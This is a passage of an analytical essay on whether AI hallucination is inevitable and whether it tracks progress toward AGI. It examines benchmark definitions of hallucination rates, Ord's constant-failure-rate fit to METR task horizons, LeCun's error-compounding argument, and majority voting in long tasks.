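Bowen Xu's own argument is about generalization. A learner has finite experience and must apply it to cases it hasn't met. Many different rules fit the same experience, and the "no free lunch" theorem shows that none of them is better than the others unless one assumes something about the cases to come. Xu uses Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that expects to be fed every day because it always has been, until the day the farmer kills it. In an open world, the future may not resemble the past and nobody has fixed the tasks in advance, so an intelligent system always runs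 some risk of making the turkey's mistake.

He distinguishes false memorization, in which a model contradicts something in its training data, from false generalization, in which it extrapolates incorrectly from that data. Developers can in principle correct false memorization because the training data is finite, but they can't eliminate false generalization. Training another model to detect the errors doesn't solve the problem, because the detector also has to generalize.

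He also rejects "I don't know" as a cure. He argues that someone who has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2, and that a machine that declined because it had never seen that question would be no more than a database. This objection applies to a machine that declines everything new, but it doesn't rule out one that generalizes freely and adds a warning when it is unsure. Such a machine would still make mistakes, including some confident ones when the world changed without notice. But many of its wrong generalizations would no longer be hallucinations under the definition Kim's group prefers, which counts only confident errors.

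His conclusion undermines the critics' argument, even though it sounds like their own. He thinks false generalization affects any intelligence in an open world, including people. He recommends tolerating it and making machines' errors easier for people to understand. If he is right, an AGI would hallucinate too, and critics who cite his paper to support premise 3 would have to give up the claim in premise 2 that a general intelligence must not hallucinate.

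### Whether "inevitable" means "frequent"

Inevitable hallucinations need not be frequent, as *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki et al., 2025) shows most clearly. The paper first strengthens the diagonal result by constructing a single ground truth on which every language model makes infinitely many errors, even when an input can have more than one acceptable output. It then shows that, with enough good training data and suitable algorithms, the probability that a model meets an input it gets wrong can be made arbitrarily close to zero.

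The two results are compatible because an infinite set of inputs can have a very small total probability. In the diagonal construction, state 20 errs on s₂₀ and every input after it. Suppose people ask s₀ half the time, s₁ a quarter of the time, s₂ an eighth of the time, and so on. State 20 still errs on infinitely many inputs, but together they make up only about one in a million of the questions people ask.

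*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* claims that fundamental limits and imperfect data "guarantee some baseline hallucination rate". The diagonal argument supports this only if the baseline can be arbitrarily small. Cossio more sensibly concludes from the same theorems that developers should aim to reduce and manage hallucination rather than eliminate it.

However, "enough good training data" is hard to get. Kalai and Vempala observe that in many natural distributions, a constant share of the entities appears exactly once, no matter how large the dataset becomes. More text adds second mentions of some obscure people but also first mentions of others. The rate at which a base model invents facts about such people may therefore fall slowly or not at all as the training text grows. Large reductions have to come from teaching the model to decline to answer or from letting it look things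 up.

*PhantomBench* (2026) provides further evidence that rarity matters by testing models on concepts that don't exist. Testers often can't verify answers about rare, specialized concepts, but they know that anything a model presents as fact about an invented concept is a fabrication. The study finds that models treat invented concepts much as they treat rare ones, so testers can substitute one for the other. A question about an invented concept also falsely assumes that the concept exists, so a model may fail by going along with the user as well as by misjudging its own knowledge.

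The paper also describes as well established that models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in their training data. The theorems allow a very low average rate of fabrication, but an average over everyone's questions doesn't show this difference. Rare and specialized terms are common in medicine and law, where many users turn to a model because they lack the expertise to judge its answers. Those users will encounter fabrications much more often than someone who asks about the capital of France.

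## What hallucination rates measure and whether they track general capability

Marcus helped write a scoring scheme and a bet that were meant to make AGI testable, and both count hallucination against a system. Hallucination is worth 4 points out of 100 in the scoring scheme, but it could decide the bet on its own. Both depend on measuring hallucination, and people calculate the rates so differently that one model can look three times worse than another on one measure and about the same on a different one.

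### Four points out of a hundred

Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus, turned their definition of AGI into a score. They took ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results, and gave each ten points. A system that earns all 100 counts as an AGI. One of the abilities is retrieval from long-term memory, with six points for fluency (such as listing as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute) and four for not hallucinating.

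GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 in total, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. Each got four of the six points for fluency and none of the four for hallucination. The total therefore more than doubled with no gain in the hallucination score, which accounted for only four of the 43 points GPT-5 still lacked. Storing new memories, where both models also scored zero, accounted for ten. Hendrycks and colleagues still listed both totals on the project's website in August 2026.

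The zeros may hide some improvement. To earn the four points, a model needs a hallucination rate below 5% on OpenAI's SimpleQA questions, and the paper describes no partial credit. A model that went from 60% to 6% would still score zero. It's also unclear whether the 5% is a share of all the questions or only of those the model answered. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% of all the questions and 54% of those it answered, so it fails either way. But if the 5% is a share of all the questions, a model that declined every one would pass, even though the points are meant for retrieving memories.

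Testers must also switch off search and other tools. Hendrycks's group regards search as a way of compensating for a weak memory, so a model that looked up every fact and never made one up would get no credit for it. This rule makes sense for a definition meant to measure a mind, but much less if AGI means doing most of people's work, since people routinely look things up at work.

How much the zeros matter depends on how the scores are combined. With simple addition, a system could score 96 while hallucinating freely. Hendrycks's group named hallucination among the barriers that made a score of 100 unlikely within a year, and warned that a total can hide a crippling weakness. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights, under which a system that scores 90% on speed gets nine points even if it can't retain anything new. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*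 (2025) uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so one very low score pulls down the overall result. On memory retrieval, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have a weighted average of 40.2 out of 100 but a weighted geometric mean of 0.3. A zero that takes only a few points off a sum can therefore bring a geometric mean close to zero. This makes too much depend on the pass mark, because a model that narrowly misses 5% gets the same zero as one that constantly invents things.

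### A bet that hallucination could settle

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage list ten tasks and bet on how many AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. If a panel of judges finds that it can do at least eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. The odds reflect Brundage's confidence, and they warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them. Both agree that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Ten completely separate systems would not count, and each task must be feasible with no more than about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

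Three of the tasks prohibit made-up content. A system must summarize a new film without making anything up, write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without obvious hallucinations, and write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases. Two others, answering questions about a new novel and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, require reliability but don't mention hallucination.

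A system that failed all three no-invention tasks could complete at most seven of the ten, so hallucination alone could win the bet for Marcus. Eliminating hallucination wouldn't be enough for Brundage to win, however, because three other tasks require Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries, and failing those would also leave seven. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance, but that figure covers all ten tasks, so it reveals little about what they expected of hallucination.

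The bet's terms do not forbid a system from looking up the cases it cites or checking an obituary against a newspaper archive. The bet therefore tests what a whole system can produce, while the AGI score tests what a model remembers. A model that remembers poorly but reliably checks facts could do badly on the AGI score and still pass these parts of the bet.

### One set of answers, three rates

The hallucination rates cited most often below come from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Its test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from tax to software libraries. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were too easy for leading models. Models take the test without tools and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong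 answer.

A second model grades the replies. One question is about the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is wrong, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as declining. The hallucination rate is then

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly correct} + \text{declined}}$$

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none, counting only the questions it failed to get right.

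Suppose that, out of 100 questions, model A gets 60 right and 30 wrong and declines 10, while model B gets 20 right and 8 wrong and declines 72. The table gives three possible hallucination rates for each model. It also gives the net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which Jackson and colleagues also report.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, as a share of all answers that were not correct | 30/40 = 75% | 8/80 = 10% |
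| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 30/100 = 30% | 8/100 = 8% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 30/90 = 33% | 8/28 = 29% |
| Net score | 30 | 12 |

A's rate on the first measure is seven and a half times B's. Yet the answers they gave were false almost equally often, and A gave three times as many correct ones. The first measure can also rise when a model learns more. If A learned the answers to the ten questions it declined, it would have 70 right and 30 wrong, and its rate would rise from 75% to 100%.

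Real models showed a similar pattern at the launch in November 2025. Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had the lowest hallucination rate at 26%, while GPT-5 on its high setting had a rate of 81%. But Haiku got only 16% of the questions right, and GPT-5 got 39%. These figures imply that Haiku was wrong on about 22% of all the questions and GPT-5 on about 49%. Leaving aside partly correct answers, Haiku was wrong on 58% of the questions it answered and GPT-5 on 56%. Haiku declined to answer much more often, but the answers it gave were no more reliable.

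The net score is harder to game. A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of 0%, but its net score is also 0. At launch, that score would still have ranked fourth out of 36 models, since only three got more questions right than wrong. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, taking off one point for a wrong answer is the same as telling a model to answer whenever it is more than 50% confident, which is far too low a threshold for a pharmacist. Jackson and colleagues have considered cutting the penalty to half a point, which would lower the threshold to one third.

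Graders also have to decide what counts as declining to answer. In one example from their instructions, a model replies that it doesn't know who first proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is the right answer, but the reply counts as no attempt. That is fair because the model said it didn't know, but most people would find the reply more useful than no answer.

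### Answers from memory and answers from a source

Whether the model is given a source matters as much as the denominator. Vectara, which sells document-search software, runs a well-known leaderboard on which models summarize documents and a detection program checks whether each document supports its summary. A model can do well without knowing the subject, even by copying out a sentence or two. SimpleQA and PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about public figures, provide no source, so their results depend on what the model remembers and how readily it declines to answer. A low hallucination rate on summaries is useful to a lawyer who wants a contract condensed, but it is weak evidence about whether the same model will invent a precedent from memory.

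Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmarks (2025) separately test answers based on a supplied document, memory, search and images. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the search test and 35% lower on the memory test. But The Decoder reported that both models had a hallucination rate of 88% on AA-Omniscience.

The two results are compatible. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro third for accuracy, behind two models that answered 39% of the questions correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore failed to answer at least 61% correctly, and with a hallucination rate of 88%, it gave wrong answers to at least 54% of all the questions. Artificial Analysis later reported an accuracy of 56% for Gemini 3 Pro, which at the same hallucination rate means wrong answers to about 39%. The newer model gave fewer wrong answers because it knew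 more, though it was just as likely to guess when it didn't know.

BullshitBench tests whether a model challenges questions with a false premise. Its 100 questions sound plausible but make no sense, such as how switching from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention. In April 2026, The Decoder (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 pushed back on about 45% of them, much the same as GPT-5.4, while the more powerful GPT-5.5 Pro pushed back on only about 35%. Anthropic's models did best overall. A model can know all the relevant facts and still fail this test by going along with the person who asked.

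### The record from 2025 to 2026

The best-known rise in hallucination came in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two models that reason at length before they answer. Their system card lists PersonQA hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for the older o1. This looks like a clear case of hallucination getting worse as models improve.

However, o3 also got more of the questions right, 59% against o1's 47%. If all these figures are shares of the whole question set, as their totals suggest, o1 gave no definite answer to 37% of the questions and o3 to only 8%. OpenAI similarly explained that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more accurate and more inaccurate ones. The smaller o4-mini did worse, answering more questions than o1 but getting only 36% right. The denominator matters here too, because Artificial Analysis' formula would give o3 a hallucination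 rate of about 80% and o4-mini about 75%, reversing their order.

AA-Omniscience gives a longer record. Artificial Analysis listed results for March, April and September 2026, all on the original questions. Its pages usually name only the leaders on each measure, but the share of wrong answers can be calculated from accuracy and either the hallucination rate or the net score. In the table, the shares of wrong answers and the rates marked with a tilde were calculated this way and could be off by a few points because of rounding.

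| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | ~22% | 26% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | ~49% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | ~39% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | ~22% | ~49% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | ~37% | ~86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67% | ~24% | ~73% |

Press figures sometimes differ from these. The Decoder gave the 81% to GPT-5.1, for example, whereas Jackson and colleagues give it to GPT-5.

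From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the share of right answers rose by 18 points and the share of wrong ones fell by about 12. Users would be better off with the newer model, even though its hallucination rate went up. From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of right answers barely changed, while the share of wrong ones fell from about 39% to 22%. Google's changes got the model to stop answering many of the questions it would have got wrong, rather than teaching it more of these facts.

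In early September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, according to Artificial Analysis. It has about one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Grok 4 has three trillion, by Elon Musk's account, and a rate of 64%. A model as small as MiniCPM5-1B can store little expert knowledge in 42 subjects, so there must have been a very large number of questions it couldn't answer correctly. Its rate was 1% because it declined nearly all of them instead of giving wrong answers. Hallucination rates therefore don't measure closeness to AGI, since by that measure MiniCPM5-1B would have been the closest of the models measured.

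In October 2026 Artificial Analysis revised its question set. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, half as many as before. The company removed questions that models had mastered and the 600 it had previously published, corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong, and added new ones. It also changed the grading model. It warns that the new scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones, so the 26% from November 2025 and the figures for November 2026 can't be used to show a trend.

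The break probably affects accuracy more than the hallucination rate. Removing a question that a model got right lowers its accuracy but leaves its rate unchanged, because the formula ignores correct answers. New and corrected questions can change both. Claude Fable 5.1 was tested on both versions at maximum effort, which allows a rough check. Its accuracy went from 67% to 68% and its implied rate from about 73% to 69%, a difference that rounding could almost explain. But one model isn't enough to link the two series, and most models scored lower on the new questions.

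On the new version, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate in November 2026, at 4%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Argon isn't among the top three models for net score, which all scored at least 46, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. Argon therefore makes far fewer false statements than Fable but also answers far fewer questions correctly.

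### Capability, knowledge and caution

Jackson and colleagues compared their results with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then combined ten other tests of subjects such as mathematics, science and coding. They found that a high score on the index didn't reliably predict a low hallucination rate. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but often guessed. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that scored below the leaders on many tests, had a hallucination rate of 51%, among the lowest at the launch. Among models whose size is public, the larger ones generally knew more but didn't consistently hallucinate less.

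Repeating the comparison with the current index would be partly circular, because Artificial Analysis now includes AA-Omniscience in it. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 100%, makes up 5%. Hendrycks's group gave hallucination a similar weight, 4%. The index also shares a weakness with that group's measure, since a model that declined every question would get all five points for hallucination.

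Gemini 3.1 Pro scored nine points higher on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a separate measure of capability, than Gemini 2.5 Pro, from eight months earlier. On AA-Omniscience, its accuracy was also higher (55%, up from at most 39%) and its hallucination rate lower (about 49%, down from 88%). But Gemini 3 Pro, which came between them, had already made the full gain in accuracy and still hallucinated at the old rate. OpenAI's models don't show hallucination falling as capability rises either, since the rate increased from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. A handful of models can't establish or rule out a correlation, but these do show that capability and hallucination rates can move separately.

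A hallucination rate combines a model's knowledge (how many questions it would get right if it had to answer them all), its caution (how readily it declines to answer), and its self-knowledge (how well it can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong). Critics who see hallucination as a symptom of a missing ability should care most about self-knowledge, but the published rates isolate it poorly.

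An invented example shows why. Imagine two models that would each get 60 of 100 questions right if they had to answer all of them. The first declines only 30 of the 40 questions it would get wrong, so it gets 60 right and 10 wrong. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of the 40 questions it did not get right, or 25%. The second declines 75 questions at random and gets 15 right and 10 wrong, so its rate is 10 out of 85, or about 12%. The second model's rate is about half as high, even though its refusals are unrelated to whether its answers would be right. The net score does distinguish the models, at 50 for the first and 5 for the second. To measure self-knowledge directly, testers would have to make the models answer the questions they had declined and count the errors. The Princeton study of agents comes closer to this by checking whether confidence was higher on the attempts that succeeded.

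On this evidence, accuracy tracks knowledge and, more loosely, size and general capability, while the AA-Omniscience rate mainly tracks caution. This weakens two inferences about AGI. The hallucination rate rose with o3 largely because the model answered more questions, so the rise wasn't good evidence that progress had stalled. Argon's 4% rate isn't enough to show that a missing ability has appeared, because extreme caution could produce it.

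The best evidence of self-knowledge comes from Gemini 4 Carbon, a sibling of Argon. It has the highest net score on the new questions, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and fewer than 5% wrong. Compared with Fable, it got about 9 fewer questions right per 100 and about 17 fewer wrong. Assuming that few of its other replies were partly correct, it was right on about 93% of the questions it answered. If it had declined questions at random, it would have scored about 93% by answering the whole set, on which no other model has exceeded 68%. It's far more likely that Carbon can tell, to a useful degree, which questions it can answer.

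This counts against the strong claim that language models cannot tell what they know, although Carbon may only be responding to signs that a question is obscure. It also suggests that a low rate of false answers does not always mean a model knows almost nothing. About one in fourteen of Carbon's answers was still wrong, though the questions were hard and it could not look anything up. A careful expert might do better, but nobody has reported testing human experts on these questions under the same conditions.

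All of these figures come from short questions that have a single right answer and that a model can easily decline to answer. A legal memo may contain fifty claims, and its author can't leave out half of them. Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark from the legal software company Harvey that more closely resembles this kind of work and the legal task in the Marcus–Brundage bet. Models prepare documents for 120 legal tasks, and three judges check each document against a list of criteria and the source material. A document that meets every criterion but contains one material hallucination scores zero.

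## Whether errors build up or get caught in long tasks

A mistake that does little harm in a single answer can ruin a job with a thousand steps. Yann LeCun turned this into a general argument against language models in March 2023, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". "Autoregressive" means that a model produces each token from the tokens before it. If e is the probability that a new token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, the probability that an answer of n tokens is still correct is

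$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

The same formula applies to larger steps, such as an agent's actions. With a 1% error rate per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 37%, and for 1,000 steps it is 0.004%. LeCun grants that training can make e smaller, but he thinks longer outputs will still be less likely to be correct while models generate text this way. The blogger Sean Pedersen applies the argument to AGI in *Popping the AGI Bubble*, concluding that long, complex jobs will stay difficult for autonomous agents "regardless of scale improvements".

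### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that their rate is constant and that the model never recovers from them. LeCun's slides, as quoted by PPC Land, state the first assumption as "assuming independence of errors". In *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether a model might instead correct itself and drift back toward the truth.

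What counts as an error also matters. Most odd word choices don't make an answer wrong. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and reaches the right answer half the time, its rate of errors that do make the answer wrong can't be above about 0.007% per token. An error rate of 1% is far too high an estimate for tokens, though it may be realistic for a step such as choosing the right flight.

The assumption about recovery makes the most difference. Suppose an agent that is on track goes wrong on 1% of steps, but then has a 20% chance at each later step of noticing and repairing the error. In the long run it is on track 0.2/(0.01 + 0.2), or about 95%, of the time, and this doesn't fall as the task gets longer. Miranda (2026) argues more generally in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that LeCun's algebra is fine but may be a poor model of systems that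 can recover. Some errors can't be undone, however, such as deleting the only copy of a database. If one error in a hundred is of that kind, the chance of avoiding them all is 90% over 1,000 steps but only 37% over 10,000.

A check has a similar effect if it catches errors before they do damage. Suppose a check catches 95% of errors and never rejects good work, and the agent gets the step right when it tries again. The error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.05%, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to about 61%. Over 10,000 steps, the chance is only 0.7%. The check lets the agent complete tasks about twenty times as long with the same chance of success, but that chance keeps falling as tasks get longer unless the check improves too.

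Small improvements in the model also go a long way. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps H that a model can complete with a success rate s, if it gets each step right with probability p:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. On a test of single steps, this improvement would be less than one percentage point and might look as if progress had stopped.

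### A constant rate of failure

Data from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, provide some evidence that real agents behave roughly as LeCun's formula predicts. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and measured how often models completed tasks of each length. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

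Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results fitted a very simple model, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. An agent's 50% horizon is then its half-life, as with a radioactive atom, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The model also predicts how much shorter the horizon gets when the required success rate goes up:

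$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

For 99% success, the horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% one, and each of Karpathy's further nines divides it by ten again.

Ord thought the fit suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which the agent must get right, and that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. The 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, was about a quarter of its 50% horizon, which was close enough to his prediction given the noise. Later models have moved further from his prediction.

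| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon on Ord's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 1 h 33 min |

These are METR's figures from its original suite, with the GPT-5 figures taken from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The last column is Ord's ratio applied to the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, his ratio overestimates the length of task the model could do fairly reliably by a factor of more than three.

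But the gap also counts against LeCun. Starting from the 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a constant failure rate would put the 50% horizon at about 84 minutes, but it was actually nearly five hours. Success falls with task length much more slowly than the formula implies. Ord changed his mind in 2026 and wrote that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". This may be because an agent that has got through the first hour of a task has probably understood it.

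*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curves can't establish this, because they average over different kinds of tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 20 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent's failure rate is constant within every task. Yet its 50% horizon is 3 hours 14 minutes and its 80% horizon is 41 minutes, a ratio of 0.21, because it fails most of the hard tasks early and the tasks that remain are mainly easy. Ord himself had noted this possibility in 2025. Zhao proves that, for curves of the shape METR fits, the failure rate within a task could be falling, constant or rising whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Opus 4.5.

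If agents failed at random, repeated runs of the same task would often give mixed results. Zhao reports that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, against about 60% if the runs were independent. So whether an agent fails depends heavily on the particular task and much less on chance during the run. Zhao's own tests on the original suite suggest, if anything, that failure rates rise within a task, but the tests rest on assumptions that the data can't verify. On METR's newer suite, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

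People's success rates in METR's data also fell more slowly than they would under a constant failure rate. People had about a 50% chance of completing tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their earlier failures, or that the average combined people of different abilities. The second explanation also undermines the conclusion about agents.

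### METR's figures for 2026

METR (2026) reports that changing its set of tasks in January 2026 raised its horizon estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and for Opus 4.5 by 11%, and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, although the models hadn't changed. In February, on the new suite, METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that by April the 50% horizon was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few that were clearly too hard for it. In May METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that it couldn't measure reliably beyond that with its existing tasks.

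Human task time is a flawed unit for measuring AI ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would barely change how fast they double.

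Whether errors build up depends partly on the kind of task. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* repeats several limitations that METR had itself listed for its task suite: software can score all the tasks automatically, no other agents are involved, and very few tasks punish a mistake. Such a suite leaves out many situations in which an early error would be hard to notice or impossible to undo. METR examined a sample of failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) and found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes, while older ones tended to repeat failed actions. The newer models still struggled in environments without clear feedback.

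Results from everyday work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated in November 2026 that agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as proof that METR's benchmark greatly overstates what agents can do in practice. The data certainly show that an agent with a 16-hour horizon on METR's suite can't necessarily do most 16-hour jobs half the time.

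The figures do not fit LeCun's formula well, though. If the second group of tasks is about twice as long as the first, a constant failure rate predicts a success rate of 0.46², or 21%, on the second group, but OpenAI estimates 35%. In March the success rates were 23% on the first group and 13% on the second, against a prediction of 5% for the second. Here too, a mixture of easy and hard tasks could explain the difference. Success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for software that runs finished models.

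### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested long tasks under much more controlled conditions. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning, and nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

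The error rate also rose as the task went on, so errors build up faster than LeCun's formula suggests. To find out why, the group edited the record of earlier turns that the model could see. When every earlier answer in the record was correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the group inserted, the more mistakes the models made from then on, and larger models were no less affected. The group's explanation is that models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors. Hallucinations could build up in the same way, with one false claim in a report making the next more likely.

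However, Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because they worked out each turn without referring to earlier ones. Removing the old answers from the record helped the other models. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem, perhaps because the errors they could see also influenced the check.

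Reasoning also let models complete much longer tasks. The group tested how many additions a model could do in one go with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning step by step, DeepSeek-V3 could do no more than six. With reasoning, GPT-5 did 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 did 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 120. If the error rate is constant, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using puzzles and calculations, with prompts that spelled out the method. Accuracy declined with length much as it would if small random errors were adding up, which is evidence against the idea that the models' reasoning collapses at some point. This is the strongest support for LeCun's formula, but it comes from tasks where a model works alone, without tools or anyone to point out its mistakes. Sinha and colleagues warn that success on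 their task is necessary but far from sufficient for long real-world jobs. They also note that they gave models no credit for later correcting a mistake.

### A million steps by voting

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that looks hopeless under the formula, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks. At one error per 1,000 moves, the chance of making them all without an error is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶.

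Their system made separate calls to the model for every move. Each call received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned one move and the new position. The system kept asking for the same move until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, the votes are independent, and all the wrong votes agree (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

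$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

If p is 99.9%, requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of solving the whole puzzle, and requiring a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The group used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length, with a required lead of three votes, and the system made every move correctly.

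This refutes the claim that an unreliable model can't be part of a reliable system. It is weaker evidence about ordinary work because the puzzle suits the method so well. The prompt supplied a strategy that allows only one correct move at each point, so simple software could count identical answers as votes. A short description of the disks gave each call all the information it needed about earlier moves. The researchers also knew the right answer to every step in advance, which let them measure error rates on a sample, choose the cheapest model and confirm the result. They point out that a few lines of conventional code could have solved the puzzle, but their aim was to test how far models could carry out instructions.

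Much of the difficulty in most long tasks is breaking them into steps, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open how a system could learn to do that by itself. Their method also needs small steps, because its cost rises exponentially with the number of steps in each call. That may be why Sinha and colleagues found that voting on complete answers helped only marginally. *LEAD* (2026), which uses the same puzzle and another called Checkers Jumping, confirms the benefit of giving each call only the current state, so that earlier mistakes can't affect later steps. Its subtitle refers to a "no-recovery bottleneck", which could arise because a call given only the current state can't detect that an earlier move was a mistake.

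### When the voters share a mistake

Voting works because different runs tend to go wrong in different places. Suppose three runs each have a 10% chance of error. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if half the errors come from a misconception that all the runs share, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time, and adding more runs cannot bring this below 5%.

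Voting does harm when the wrong answer is the most likely one. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong one 60% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the right answer's chance of winning to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten reduces it to under 2%. This happens with popular myths and with famous quotations that the training text usually credits to the wrong person. The system would present the error with near-unanimous support.

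Shared errors occurred even in the Towers of Hanoi. If the errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. This happened much more often when the system accepted long or badly formatted answers. The error rate was about one in 1,000 for short answers but closer to one in ten for those over roughly 700 tokens, where the reasoning had usually become confused. So the system discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format and asked again, though one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

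METR's unanimous results suggest that the problem is common in longer and more varied work. When an agent fails every run of a task, running it again often won't help, even if its wrong answers differ. A second model from another company might have different blind spots, but if both were trained on much the same text, they may well share the most common ones.

### Tests and machine-checked proofs

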